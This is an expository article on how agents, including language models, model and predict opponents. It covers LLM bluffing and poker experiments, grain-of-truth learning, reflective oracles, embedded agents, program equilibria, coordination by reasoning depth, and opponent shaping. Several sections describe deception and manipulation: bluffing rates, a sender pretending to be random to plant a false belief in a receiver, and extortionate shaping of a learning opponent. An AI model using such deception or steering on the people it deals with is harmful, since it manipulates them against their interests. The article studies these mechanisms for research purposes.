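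The correction withdrew Kimi K2's results and a reported trade-off between modelling what a partner knows and reasoning recursively about an opponent. Among the valid answers, bluffing rates ranged from 11% to 73%. A fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted its choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model. When the researchers reworded the rules, GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. Only the original wording mentioned bluffing by name, which may have lowered GPT-4o mini's rate. A change that large makes it hard to treat GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate as a measure of how deeply it reasons about its opponent.

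### Inferring an opponent's depth from its play

Real opponents don't usually reveal how deeply they reason, so Zhang and Sarkar repeated their experiment without describing the opponent. Instead, the models could look up 30 of its past actions, which matched its reasoning level closely enough to identify that level. The games were the ring game, a modified money request game, an auction in which every bidder pays, and a game in which two players claim shares of a fixed total. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the four models.

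| Game | Right action when told the opponent's level | Right action when shown past play |
|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a total | 49–88% | 1–3% |

In the auction, the models were usually only one level off, but they were almost never that close when dividing a total. They did better when they wrote in their traces that the opponent was thinking about their own choice. Qwen's accuracy, for example, was 29.6% with such a statement and 12.4% without one. But the models may have written these statements more often in the easier games, which would produce the same pattern even if the statements didn't help.

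Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found a similar difference with GPT-5.4. They used hide and seek, with opponents based on the learning agents that Devaine and colleagues designed. These opponents are programs, so the researchers knew exactly what each one believed at every step. When GPT-5.4 had to estimate the opponent's belief about the other player's next move, it identified the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions. When the researchers supplied the true belief, the figure rose to 96.3%.

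In a larger test without this help, GPT-5.4's estimates of the opponent's belief had an average squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 that always answering 50% would have given. That answer was hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs were mostly close to 50%, but GPT-5.4 still gained nothing from trying to track them. The benefit of being given the true belief is also limited evidence of theory of mind, because a simple rule can turn a supplied belief into a good choice.

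Asking a model to write down a prediction before each move had mixed effects in live play. GPT-5.4 gained 9 points per 50-round match as the hider against a second-order opponent, but did not clearly benefit as the seeker. Qwen 2.5 32B lost 27 to 32 points against an opponent that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones.

Language models do better when an opponent follows a fixed pattern for a long time. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared frontier language models with 411 people who played rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 programs. The language models won more often than the people did, including against more complex programs, and a model fitted to their choices suggested that they formed a more sophisticated picture of their opponents. Each match lasted 300 rounds, and a player who tracked a program's pattern could fully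 exploit it. A language model can learn such a pattern without representing what the opponent believes.

*Not Yet* (2026) found that people did better than language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their troops among several battlefields. People and models submitted their strategies in advance, so they had to guess how others would divide their troops. They could not adapt to an opponent's pattern over hundreds of rounds, as players can in rock, paper, scissors.

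### Do models act on what they believe?

An agent can model its opponent correctly and still choose badly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared what probes could decode from a model's activations, what the model reported when asked, and what it did. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated matrix games, a form of poker, and the Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word.

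In four of five tests, the probes identified hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, more accurately than the models' own reports did. But the probes were less accurate when an inference took several steps. With the larger models, they identified which of two types an opponent was over 75% of the time when the model only had to compare the opponent's actions with two stated strategies. Accuracy fell, sometimes nearly to chance, when the model first had to work out each type's strategy from its payoffs.

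The researchers also shifted the models' activations towards a particular belief to see whether the models would act on it. In the matrix games, this shifted their choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials. In poker, it did no better than chance for gpt-oss. The models also favoured whichever action the prompt listed first, even when the decoded belief supported the other one. Writing the belief into the prompt affected their choices more strongly, but did not reliably increase their scores.

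A probe might combine information that the model never combines, so the decoded beliefs may overstate what the model had inferred. The matrix-game prompts also required a one-letter answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

Whether a model writes down its belief before it acts seems to matter. In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, the models usually stated what they expected the opponent to do and then chose an action consistent with that prediction. However, at level 10 of the money request game, when the models had to infer the opponent's level from its play, they predicted its action almost exactly but then made the level-0 choice in 64 of 80 trials.

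*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) asked for beliefs separately, after the models had acted, and found a much weaker connection between beliefs and actions. In situations where a model's action depended on the state of the game, a Qwen model's actions fitted its stated beliefs only 19 percentage points more often than chance. The figure was 17 points for a Mistral model, and an OLMo model did slightly worse than chance. The models were told to assume an unexploitable opponent when asked for their beliefs but not when choosing an action, so the prompts may explain some of the mismatch.

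A model's beliefs about its opponent also matter more for some choices than for others. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examined games against opponents such as tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's previous move. The model was wrong about the opponent in almost half of the tit-for-tat rounds. When it identified tit-for-tat, it learned to cooperate. Identifying the opponent mattered less when the best response was to defect, because the model already preferred to defect when it was unsure.

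### Does opponent modelling help the strongest models?

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on card games that they could not have seen. A program generated 50 two-player betting games with different rules, and 12 models played over 40,000 matches. The models were GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error.

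Another language model scored 9,778 reasoning traces for how much the player considered its opponent, its own private information and future moves. Reasoning more about private information went with higher winnings in games where such information mattered most, and the same was true of planning ahead. Reasoning more about the opponent showed no such benefit.

One likely reason is that the models had little to learn from, since each match lasted a single deal and they did not know who they were playing or remember anything from earlier deals. Another is that the strongest models could do well without modelling their opponents in detail. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for 27 of the games, and five leading models broke even against an opponent that played it. In the positions the researchers could score, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's actions were at least as good as any alternative.

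An agent that plays close to equilibrium is protected from exploitation, but it misses chances to exploit a weaker opponent. To measure what a model could gain from knowing its opponent, the researchers had three models write fixed strategies for 20 of the games. Players who could read their opponent's strategy won about 0.7 more chips per game than players who could not. On five games, they also scored play from 0 (the worst possible response to the strategy) to 1 (the best).

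| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 could therefore exploit an opponent almost perfectly when given an accurate description of its strategy. Llama's score did not change, so an accurate model of the opponent does little to help an agent that cannot work out the best response.

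## Can two agents predict each other consistently?

Two agents predict each other consistently if both predictions come true when the agents act on them. In the milk example, if Ana predicts that Ben will not buy milk and Ben predicts that she will, she buys a carton, he doesn't, and both are right.

In matching pennies, Ana wants the two coins to match and Ben wants them to differ, so no pair of definite predictions is consistent.

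| Ana expects Ben to show | Ben expects Ana to show | Ana shows | Ben shows | Who was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails | Ana |
| Heads | Tails | Heads | Heads | Ben |
| Tails | Heads | Tails | Tails | Ben |
| Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads | Ana |

The players can avoid the contradiction by predicting probabilities. If each expects the other to show heads half the time, and each chooses at random, both forecasts are accurate. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. But a player who expects heads half the time does equally well with either side, so it has no reason to choose at random.

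Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise, so consistent predictions always exist in such games. Explaining how two agents could arrive at them is harder.

### Simulating an equal

Ana can predict Ben by simulating him in full only if he is simpler than she is. Suppose each has 1,000 units of memory and needs 100 to choose an action. That leaves Ana 900 for modelling Ben, but a complete running model of him needs 1,000, because it has to hold everything in his memory, including his model of her.

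The time each prediction takes leads to the same problem. If Ana runs Ben's whole calculation before she chooses, she takes longer than he does. If Ben also runs hers, he takes longer than she does. They cannot each take longer than the other, so neither calculation ever finishes.

This argument rules out a complete running model of an equal, but not every accurate prediction. A program can contain its own source code, because a short text can describe a long computation. If Ben is an exact copy of Ana, she does not have to store his code separately. She may also be able to predict his action from a few facts about him.

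Even unlimited memory would not give Ana a procedure that predicts every program. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains why with a version of the liar's paradox. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that looks up what the procedure predicts for it and does the opposite. A matching-pennies player that can run its opponent's prediction method can do this.

### Learning to predict each other

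Ana might instead learn to predict Ben by playing against him many times. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that this can work in an infinitely repeated game. In their model, each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions, starts with a prior over the others' strategies and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. If each player's prior gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, a condition they called a grain of truth, the players' predictions become accurate and their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

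The grain can be very small. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite a result that limits a Bayesian agent's total prediction error over the whole game:

total error ≤ log₂(1/*w*)

Here *w* is the prior probability of the truth, and the error is measured in bits. If Ana gave Ben's actual strategy a prior probability of one in a thousand, her errors add up to at most about 10 bits, however long they play. Since the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. If *w* is zero, the total has no limit, and she may keep making mistakes forever, like the observer whose list of types did not include an alternating Ben.

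Her predictions become accurate only for what actually happens, so she can stay wrong about how Ben would react to something she never does. Despite such mistakes, players in these repeated games behave approximately as they would in some Nash equilibrium.

The condition is hard to satisfy because Ben's strategy is itself a best response to his beliefs about Ana. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which it holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, which may never come, or until its opponent defects, and will then defect forever. The best response to any such beliefs is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. That strategy also fits the expected pattern, so each player has a grain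 of truth about the other. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

This no longer holds if tit-for-tat is added to the list. A player who has seen a defection may now benefit from cooperating again, since a tit-for-tat player would respond by cooperating. But none of the original strategies ever returns to cooperation, and tit-for-tat does so only after the other player has.

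Adding the missing strategy to the list may not help. If Ben adds Ana's best response to his list, his beliefs change, and his own best response may change too. If it does, Ana has to add his new best response to her list, which may change hers again. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies in it.

An agent can consider a very large set of environments and still leave out those that contain another agent like itself. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a program can generate and gives simpler ones more weight. But no program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so this set does not include an environment that contains a second AIXI.

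### Why rational learners can fail

Nachbar (1997) showed that in many repeated games, players cannot learn to predict a wide range of strategies while also having best responses that fall within that range. This result applies when the range treats the two players alike and includes simple variations on each strategy.

Matching pennies shows roughly why. Suppose Ana's strategy is definite and falls within the range. Then the range should also include a variation in which Ben works out what Ana will show and shows the opposite. If Ana could learn to predict every strategy in the range, she would eventually predict this one and start matching Ben's choices. But Ben's choice under this strategy is always the opposite of hers, so she can't learn to predict it.

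Foster and Young (2001) found a problem that no choice of prior can fix. They changed each player's payoffs in matching pennies by small random amounts that the other player did not know. A player is then indifferent between heads and tails only if its forecast has one exact value, so it nearly always prefers one side and plays it. An opponent that predicted this would exploit it, and the player would then change its behaviour, making the opponent's forecast wrong. Whatever learning method the players use, in almost every round at least one of them gives a substantial probability to an action that the other is certain not to take.

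Rational agents can still predict each other in some games. They learn to do so in the example with fixed cooperation times, and the problem largely disappears if one action is best whatever the opponent does. Prediction is hardest when each player gains by being unpredictable to the other.

### Reflective oracles

Two agents can predict each other consistently if both can consult a reflective oracle. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions, including questions that no program could answer. A reflective oracle can be asked whether the probability that program *T* outputs 1 is greater than *p*, even if *T* consults the same oracle. It must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than *p* and "no" if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

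Leike and colleagues show how random answers resolve the liar's paradox. A program queries an oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half. It then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no", so an oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

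The same thing happens in matching pennies. Suppose Ana asks whether Ben is more likely than not to show heads, and shows heads if he is and tails if he isn't, while Ben asks the same about her and does the opposite. If Ben were more likely to show heads, Ana would always show heads and Ben would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming he is less likely to show heads also leads to a contradiction. The only consistent result is that both show heads half the time, although neither program is instructed to randomise.

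Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that includes every strategy a program can carry out and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. An agent with such beliefs therefore has a grain of truth about others like it. When the agents also have to learn what game they are playing, they may never try the actions that would correct their mistakes. For this case, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Agents that do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

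Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, they give that proof for agents who know which game they are repeating.

No computer can fully implement a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one by listing the first *k* questions and searching for consistent answers, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. Its answers eventually settle on the right ones, but the program cannot detect when they are close enough. The number of possible answer tables also grows from 729 for three questions to about 10³⁰ for ten.

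All the agents must also use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a kind of "precomputed consistency". Two agents that cannot communicate would need to receive the same oracle in advance, and much of the agreement between their predictions comes from it.

### Agents that predict their own actions

An ordinary Bayesian agent treats its own policy as separate from the world it is learning about, so it updates its beliefs when it observes something but not when it acts. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions as well as their percepts (observations and rewards). Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes how the agent and everything else, including other agents, behave.

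To predict what will follow an action *a* after a history *h*, the agent first treats the action as evidence about which universe it is in:

*w*(*u* | *h*, *a*) ∝ *w*(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*a* | *h*)

Here *w* is the probability the agent assigns to universe *u*, and *u*(*a* | *h*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in that universe. The agent then averages the universes' predictions, weighted by the new probabilities.

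Suppose Ana knows that she and Ben run the same program but not which one. One candidate cooperates 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, and she considers them equally likely. At first she gives Ben a 50% chance of cooperating. If she finds herself cooperating, the first program becomes nine times as likely as the second, and her estimate for Ben rises to 82%. If she finds herself defecting, it falls to 18%. Her action is evidence about Ben's only because she is uncertain which program they share, and it does not influence his action under either program.

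Ana can make better predictions if she links her beliefs about her own policy to her beliefs about Ben's. Suppose she gives her actual policy and Ben's a prior probability of 1 in 100 each. If she treats them as unrelated, the pair has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the limit on her total prediction error is 13.3 bits. If she suspects that they are copies and gives the pair a probability of 1 in 200, the limit falls to 7.6 bits. These are upper limits, so the actual errors may not differ. Meulemans and colleagues prove that linked beliefs predict at least as well as unlinked ones on average, if the average is weighted by the agent's own prior.

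These agents must model themselves in order to use their similarity to others when modelling them. Without the term *u*(*a* | *h*), which describes Ana herself, her action could not change her beliefs about Ben. If her beliefs about her own policy are independent of her beliefs about everyone else, she behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. She must also be somewhat unsure of her own policy, because if she already knew what she would do, she would learn nothing from her action.

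This is a form of reuse, because Ana maintains one set of hypotheses about herself and Ben together instead of two models that could compete for resources. But the theory assumes agents with unlimited computation, so it does not show that a real agent could run such a joint model with a fixed amount of computation.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ana plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself, and knows it. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

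Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. Ana's choice has no effect on Ben's, so she should give his cooperation the same probability, *p*, whatever she does. She expects 1 + 2*p* points from defecting and 2*p* from cooperating, so defecting is better whatever *p* is, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what Ana should expect if she learned that she had taken it. Her copy makes the same choice she does, so she gets 2 points if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. She should therefore cooperate.

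The second row of the table applies both methods to the earlier example, in which Ana does not know which of two programs she and Ben share.

| What Ana knows | Causal: cooperate | Causal: defect | Evidential: cooperate | Evidential: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is an exact copy who makes the same choice | 2*p* | 1 + 2*p* | 2 | 1 |
| They share one of two programs that choose partly at random | 1 | 2 | 1.64 | 1.36 |

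Agents do not have to know in advance that they are copies. In another example from Meulemans and colleagues, two identical agents repeat the game but care only about the current round. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other as an unrelated player. Let *m* be the probability that an unrelated player would have defected in every round so far. If both have always defected, the probability that they are copies is

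α / (α + (1 − α) × *m*)

The two agents cooperate once the probability that they are copies exceeds one half. Suppose the prior probability α is 0.1, and an unrelated player would defect in all of the first three rounds with probability 0.14 and in all of the first four with probability 0.08. After three rounds of mutual defection, the probability that they are copies is 44%, and after four it is 58%, so both cooperate from the fifth round onward.

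The result depends on the prior. Suppose some unrelated players always defect, so that *m* never falls below 0.02. Agents who start with α = 0.01 then never become more than about 34% sure that they are copies, and therefore defect forever.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because simpler worlds deserve more weight. A world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity, so a copy gets much more weight than any one alternative. But there are many alternatives, and together they may still have more weight than the copy.

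### Embedded equilibria

In an embedded equilibrium, unlike a Nash equilibrium, a player can expect that if it chose differently, similar players would too. For actions a player sometimes takes, its expectations about the others must match how they actually behave. For actions it never takes, a separate probability distribution, *q*, specifies what the others would do. All the players know *q*, and each player's policy must be the best one given these expectations.

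With exact copies, mutual cooperation can be an embedded equilibrium. Suppose both cooperate with probability 1 − δ and both defect with probability δ, where δ shrinks towards zero. In the limit they always cooperate, but an agent considering defection still expects its copy to defect too. It has no reason to defect because it would get 1 point instead of 2.

If, under *q*, Ben would instead keep cooperating whatever Ana did, she gains by defecting, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Watching two agents cooperate cannot show which *q* is right, because they behave the same way in both cases and neither ever defects.

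Meulemans and colleagues also define a subjective version, in which each agent uses its own beliefs about actions that nobody takes. They prove that embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium under these assumptions:

- The game repeats forever, and the agents know their own payoffs and see all past actions.
- Each agent gives positive prior probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself.
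- Each agent gives every possible course of play some probability, so that it can work out what any action would be evidence of.
- Each agent calculates an exact best response to its beliefs, treating its own actions as evidence.

If all the agents also have the same beliefs, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium. The theorem does not imply that they cooperate, because the two copies that defected forever also satisfy its assumptions.

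The guarantee is much weaker when agents have to learn their rewards or see only part of what others do. An agent may then believe that any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster, and never test that belief. Meulemans and colleagues show that, with suitable beliefs, any set of fixed, deterministic policies can be a subjective equilibrium in such a setting. Treating actions as evidence may make this worse, since an agent could take a change in its own policy as a sign that it lives in a bad world.

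The paper uses reflective oracles, and a new variant of them that answers questions about the agents' own joint predictions, to satisfy the grain of truth for a large set of universes. Neither can be fully computed, and the paper acknowledges that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth.

### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would object that Ana's choice is evidence about Ben's but doesn't affect it, because their programs run separately. Whatever Ben's program does, Ana gets one more point by defecting, so someone who could see Ben's choice would advise her to defect. On this view, cooperating because it suggests that Ben will too is like avoiding a medical test because people who take it are more often ill.

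Two causal reasoners get 1 point each, while two evidential reasoners get 2. A causal decision theorist would answer that each causal reasoner faced an opponent who defected and would have got nothing by cooperating.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal reasoning suits an agent that acts on a system from outside, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the system. If the agent treats its action as an outside intervention, it ignores evidence about similar agents and may predict them less accurately.

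This reply is more convincing about prediction than about choice. A causal reasoner can also use similarity to make predictions. Ana can notice that she is about to defect, correctly infer that Ben will do the same, and still defect. The two sides disagree about what Ben would have done if she had cooperated, and observing the game cannot settle that.

In a third approach, functional decision theory, Ana chooses as if she were setting the output of the program that she and Ben share. This also leads to cooperation, but it requires saying what would happen if a program gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Meulemans and colleagues note that nobody has yet defined this precisely.

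The disagreement matters less to a programmer who builds both agents, because the programmer's decision causes both agents' choices. Even causal reasoning then favours making them cooperate with exact copies. Cooperation does not show that an agent reasons evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that learn to cooperate because they wrongly believe their environment copies their actions.

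### Programs that read each other's code

Two finite programs can cooperate without an oracle if each can see the other's code. The simplest method is to cooperate only if the two programs are identical. This takes very little computation, but an extra space in either program prevents cooperation.

A more flexible program could simulate the other program's response to it and copy the result. If both programs do this, Ana's simulates Ben's, which simulates Ana's, and so on without end. Oesterheld (2019) solved this by giving each program a small probability, *e*, of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain ends after an average of 1/*e* levels. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies the result, so both players cooperate.

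With *e* = 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average. The chance that it is longer than *n* levels is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 levels and 0.6% for 100. This estimate assumes each program can run the other directly. If every simulation slowed down everything inside it, the slowdowns would multiply, and a slowdown of more than about 5% per level would make the average running time infinite.

A program that always defects can exploit this method only slightly. Ana's program cooperates with it 5% of the time, so the defector earns 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 points on average. It would earn 2 by always cooperating. A smaller *e* reduces the risk of exploitation but makes the chain longer. At *e* = 0.01, the defector earns 1.02 points, but the average chain has 100 levels.

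The method does not extend directly to three players. If each program has to simulate both of the others, every simulation that does not stop starts two more. With *e* = 0.05 and independent random choices, the process has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

Critch (2019) used proofs instead of simulations. Each program searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It might seem that each program would be waiting for the other to cooperate first, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem gets around this:

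1. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If *S* has a short enough proof, both programs can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *S* is true.
3. The proof system can confirm step 2 by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that *S* would be true if it had a proof, then *S* does have a proof.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

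The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch proved a version with such a limit and showed that the programs cooperate if the limit is high enough. Unlike the simulating program, such a program never cooperates with one that defects against it, provided its proof system proves only true statements. But the search for a proof can be extremely long, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10³⁴ possible texts of 20 characters.

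| Method | What it needs to know about the other program | What can prevent cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The exact text | Any difference in the text |
| Simulation with random stopping | A version it can run with its own code as input | A program that never halts |
| Proof search | The full text, and formal rules for what the code does | No short enough proof that the program cooperates |

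A program can simulate another program without analysing its code. This would make simulation a better fit than proof search for two neural networks, since running a large network is usually much easier than proving how it will behave. All three methods require Ana to see the code that Ben will actually use. If he can show her a cooperative program and run a different one, her prediction will be about the wrong program.

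## What happens when one agent models the other more deeply?

In competitive games, an agent that reasons one layer more deeply than its opponent usually wins, although each further layer helps less. When two agents are trying to coordinate, however, an extra layer can make them collide. In bargaining, an agent that predicts its opponent perfectly can end up with the worse deal.

### Coordinating with a partner at the wrong depth

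Suppose Ana and Ben repeatedly have to get past a wall with two doors, each wide enough for one person. Ana and Ben each remember only which door the other chose last time. They have just collided at the left door.

| Order | What the agent expects of its partner | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing; it treats the left door as blocked. | Switches to the right |
| First | A zero-order partner will switch to the right. | Stays on the left |
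| Second | A first-order partner will stay on the left. | Switches to the right |

If Ana is zero-order and Ben is first-order, she switches, he stays, and both get through. If Ben is second-order, he expects her to stay on the left, so he switches to the right and walks into her. Both then switch back to the left for the same reasons and collide again. Two agents of the same order also keep colliding. Among these three orders, a pair succeeds only if the two orders differ by exactly one.

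Mu and colleagues tested this with agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, each built to reason at a fixed order. In one game, the agents pick A or B, a choice with the same structure as the two doors. Every match started from a failed round so that pairs could not succeed by luck. The other tasks were two grid games, in which the agents had to reach separate goals without blocking each other, and a version of the video game Overcooked, in which they cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. The table shows the range of average results across pairs. For the last three tasks, fewer steps are better, and a failure counts as the maximum number of steps.

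| Task | Orders differ by one | Orders are equal or differ by two |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, seeing the partner's last choice (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| A or B, seeing a count of past choices (points out of 75) | 75 | 0–22 |
| First grid (steps, maximum 30) | 5.9–6.1 | 23.4–30 |
| Second, narrower grid (steps, maximum 30) | 7.1–8.1 | 29.9–30 |
| Overcooked (steps, maximum 100) | 43.8–51.0 | 83.5–100 |

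Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's order. It simulates three partners, of orders zero, one and two, and compares their predictions with what the real partner does. One version always uses the simulated partner with the fewest mistakes so far. The other picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and each mistake multiplies that weight by about 0.37.

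Both adaptive versions did almost as well with fixed-order partners as an agent of the right order would have. With a zero-order partner, a second-order agent scored 0 out of 75 when it saw only the last choice, while the first adaptive version scored 75. But two copies of that first version scored 0 with each other, because they saw the same history, revised their estimates in the same way and so kept making the same choice. Two copies of the randomising version averaged 68, because chance eventually made them choose differently.

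The adaptive agents had less of an advantage with other kinds of partner. When Mu and colleagues mixed different types of agent in Overcooked, the adaptive agents needed 48 to 49 steps on average, compared with 56 to 65 for the fixed-order agents. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent with no explicit model of its partner needed 49.

Matching also mattered less in a game with three options, where two of the three avoid any given collision. Mismatched pairs scored between 35 and 66 points, and one matched pair scored only 46.5. Mu and colleagues also made the language model's output more random in this test, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the third option.

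### Deceiving a shallower opponent

In competition, a deeper agent can use its model of a shallower one to plant a false belief. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* simulates this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver accepts, they split it as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

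The simplest self-interested sender has no model of the receiver. It starts by offering nothing, raises its offer after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance. A receiver that recognises this can keep rejecting until the offer reaches about half. But the sender might instead make random offers. Rejecting one would not affect later offers, so the receiver should accept anything above its own minimum.

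A sender that models this receiver can pretend to be random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which the simple self-interested sender would never make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then offers the least the receiver will take. A truly random sender is as likely to repeat one low offer as to produce any other particular sequence, so the receiver never discovers the trick.

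A receiver that models one layer deeper expects this deception and responds with its own, rejecting low offers to make the sender think it has a high minimum. A sender that would otherwise hold out then improves its offers, which reduces the sender's lead.

The same receiver does badly when the sender is simpler than it expects. It suspects a trick, so it takes about five rounds to accept that a random sender is random, compared with two for the shallower receiver. The paper proposes this overthinking as a possible mechanism behind paranoia.

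In the simulations, however, the suspicion reduced the receiver's payoff only slightly. The receiver lost much more by mistaking the simple self-interested sender for a random one. The low opening offers did not fit a sender pretending to be random, so the receiver concluded that the sender was actually random and accepted most of its offers. The self-interested sender raises its offers only after a rejection, so the receiver never saw evidence that it was wrong.

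This is again the problem of a missing type, because the receiver considered only deceptive and random senders, and a simple self-interested sender was neither. The paper suggests letting the receiver consider every lower level, as players do in the cognitive hierarchy, but this would take more computation. It also finds that the receiver's suspicion depends on seeing the behaviour as deliberate. When all the simulated agents made noisier choices, the deep receiver interpreted random offers as mistakes by a well-meaning sender.

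### Steering what the other agent learns

An agent can also model how its opponent learns, and act so that the opponent learns something useful to it. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method, known as LOLA. Let *a* and *b* be the adjustable numbers that define Ana's and Ben's policies, and let *V*ₐ(*a*, *b*) be Ana's expected payoff. A naive learner adjusts *a* to increase *V*ₐ(*a*, *b*), as if Ben's policy were fixed. A LOLA learner instead increases

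*V*ₐ(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*)

where Δ*b* is the change Ben is about to make if he is a naive learner. That change depends on *a*, because Ben is adjusting to Ana's policy, so she can influence it.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners usually end up defecting, whereas two LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. A LOLA learner also earned more than a naive opponent. Foerster and colleagues found no further gain from anticipating a LOLA learner's updates.

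Shaping can also be exploitative. Suppose Ana cooperates with probability 0.6 after Ben cooperates and never after he defects. With the payoffs used earlier, and leaving aside the first round, Ben earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per round if he always cooperates and 1 if he always defects. His best response is to always cooperate, which earns Ana 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 per round. This is extortion, because Ben gains by giving in but Ana takes most of the benefit. It works more reliably when Ben is better at learning his best response.

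LOLA needs the opponent's payoffs and either its policy or an estimate of it. Later methods need less information. *LOQA* (2024) uses estimates of how much the opponent values each action. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained small language models to shape others using only a summary of past play. The opponent updated its policy after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after a series of five games, so it could learn how its behaviour affected the opponent's learning. The shapers exploited learning opponents in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken. In games where both players wanted to coordinate, shaping improved the joint result.

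### When both agents try to steer

A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is naive, so when two LOLA learners play each other, both have a false model of their opponent. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) study the consequences in *COLA*, using a game where Ana and Ben each choose a number. Each earns twice their own number minus the square of the two numbers' sum. When the numbers add up to 1, neither player can gain by changing only their own, and naive learners stop changing their numbers.

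A LOLA learner predicts that if it raises its number, the other learner will lower its own. Suppose two LOLA learners start at 0.5, where each earns 0. With a step size of 1, each adds 4 because both make this same prediction. Both numbers become 4.5, and each learner earns 9 − 81 = −72.

Assuming a more sophisticated opponent makes the overshoot worse here. A learner that expects a LOLA opponent adds 12, and one that expects that learner as its opponent adds 28. With small enough steps, adding layers of modelling leads to consistent updates, in which each learner correctly anticipates the other's. Willi and colleagues trained neural networks to find such updates directly. Correcting the false model does not remove the problem, however, because they proved that even consistent learners can abandon a stable outcome when each expects the other to adapt.

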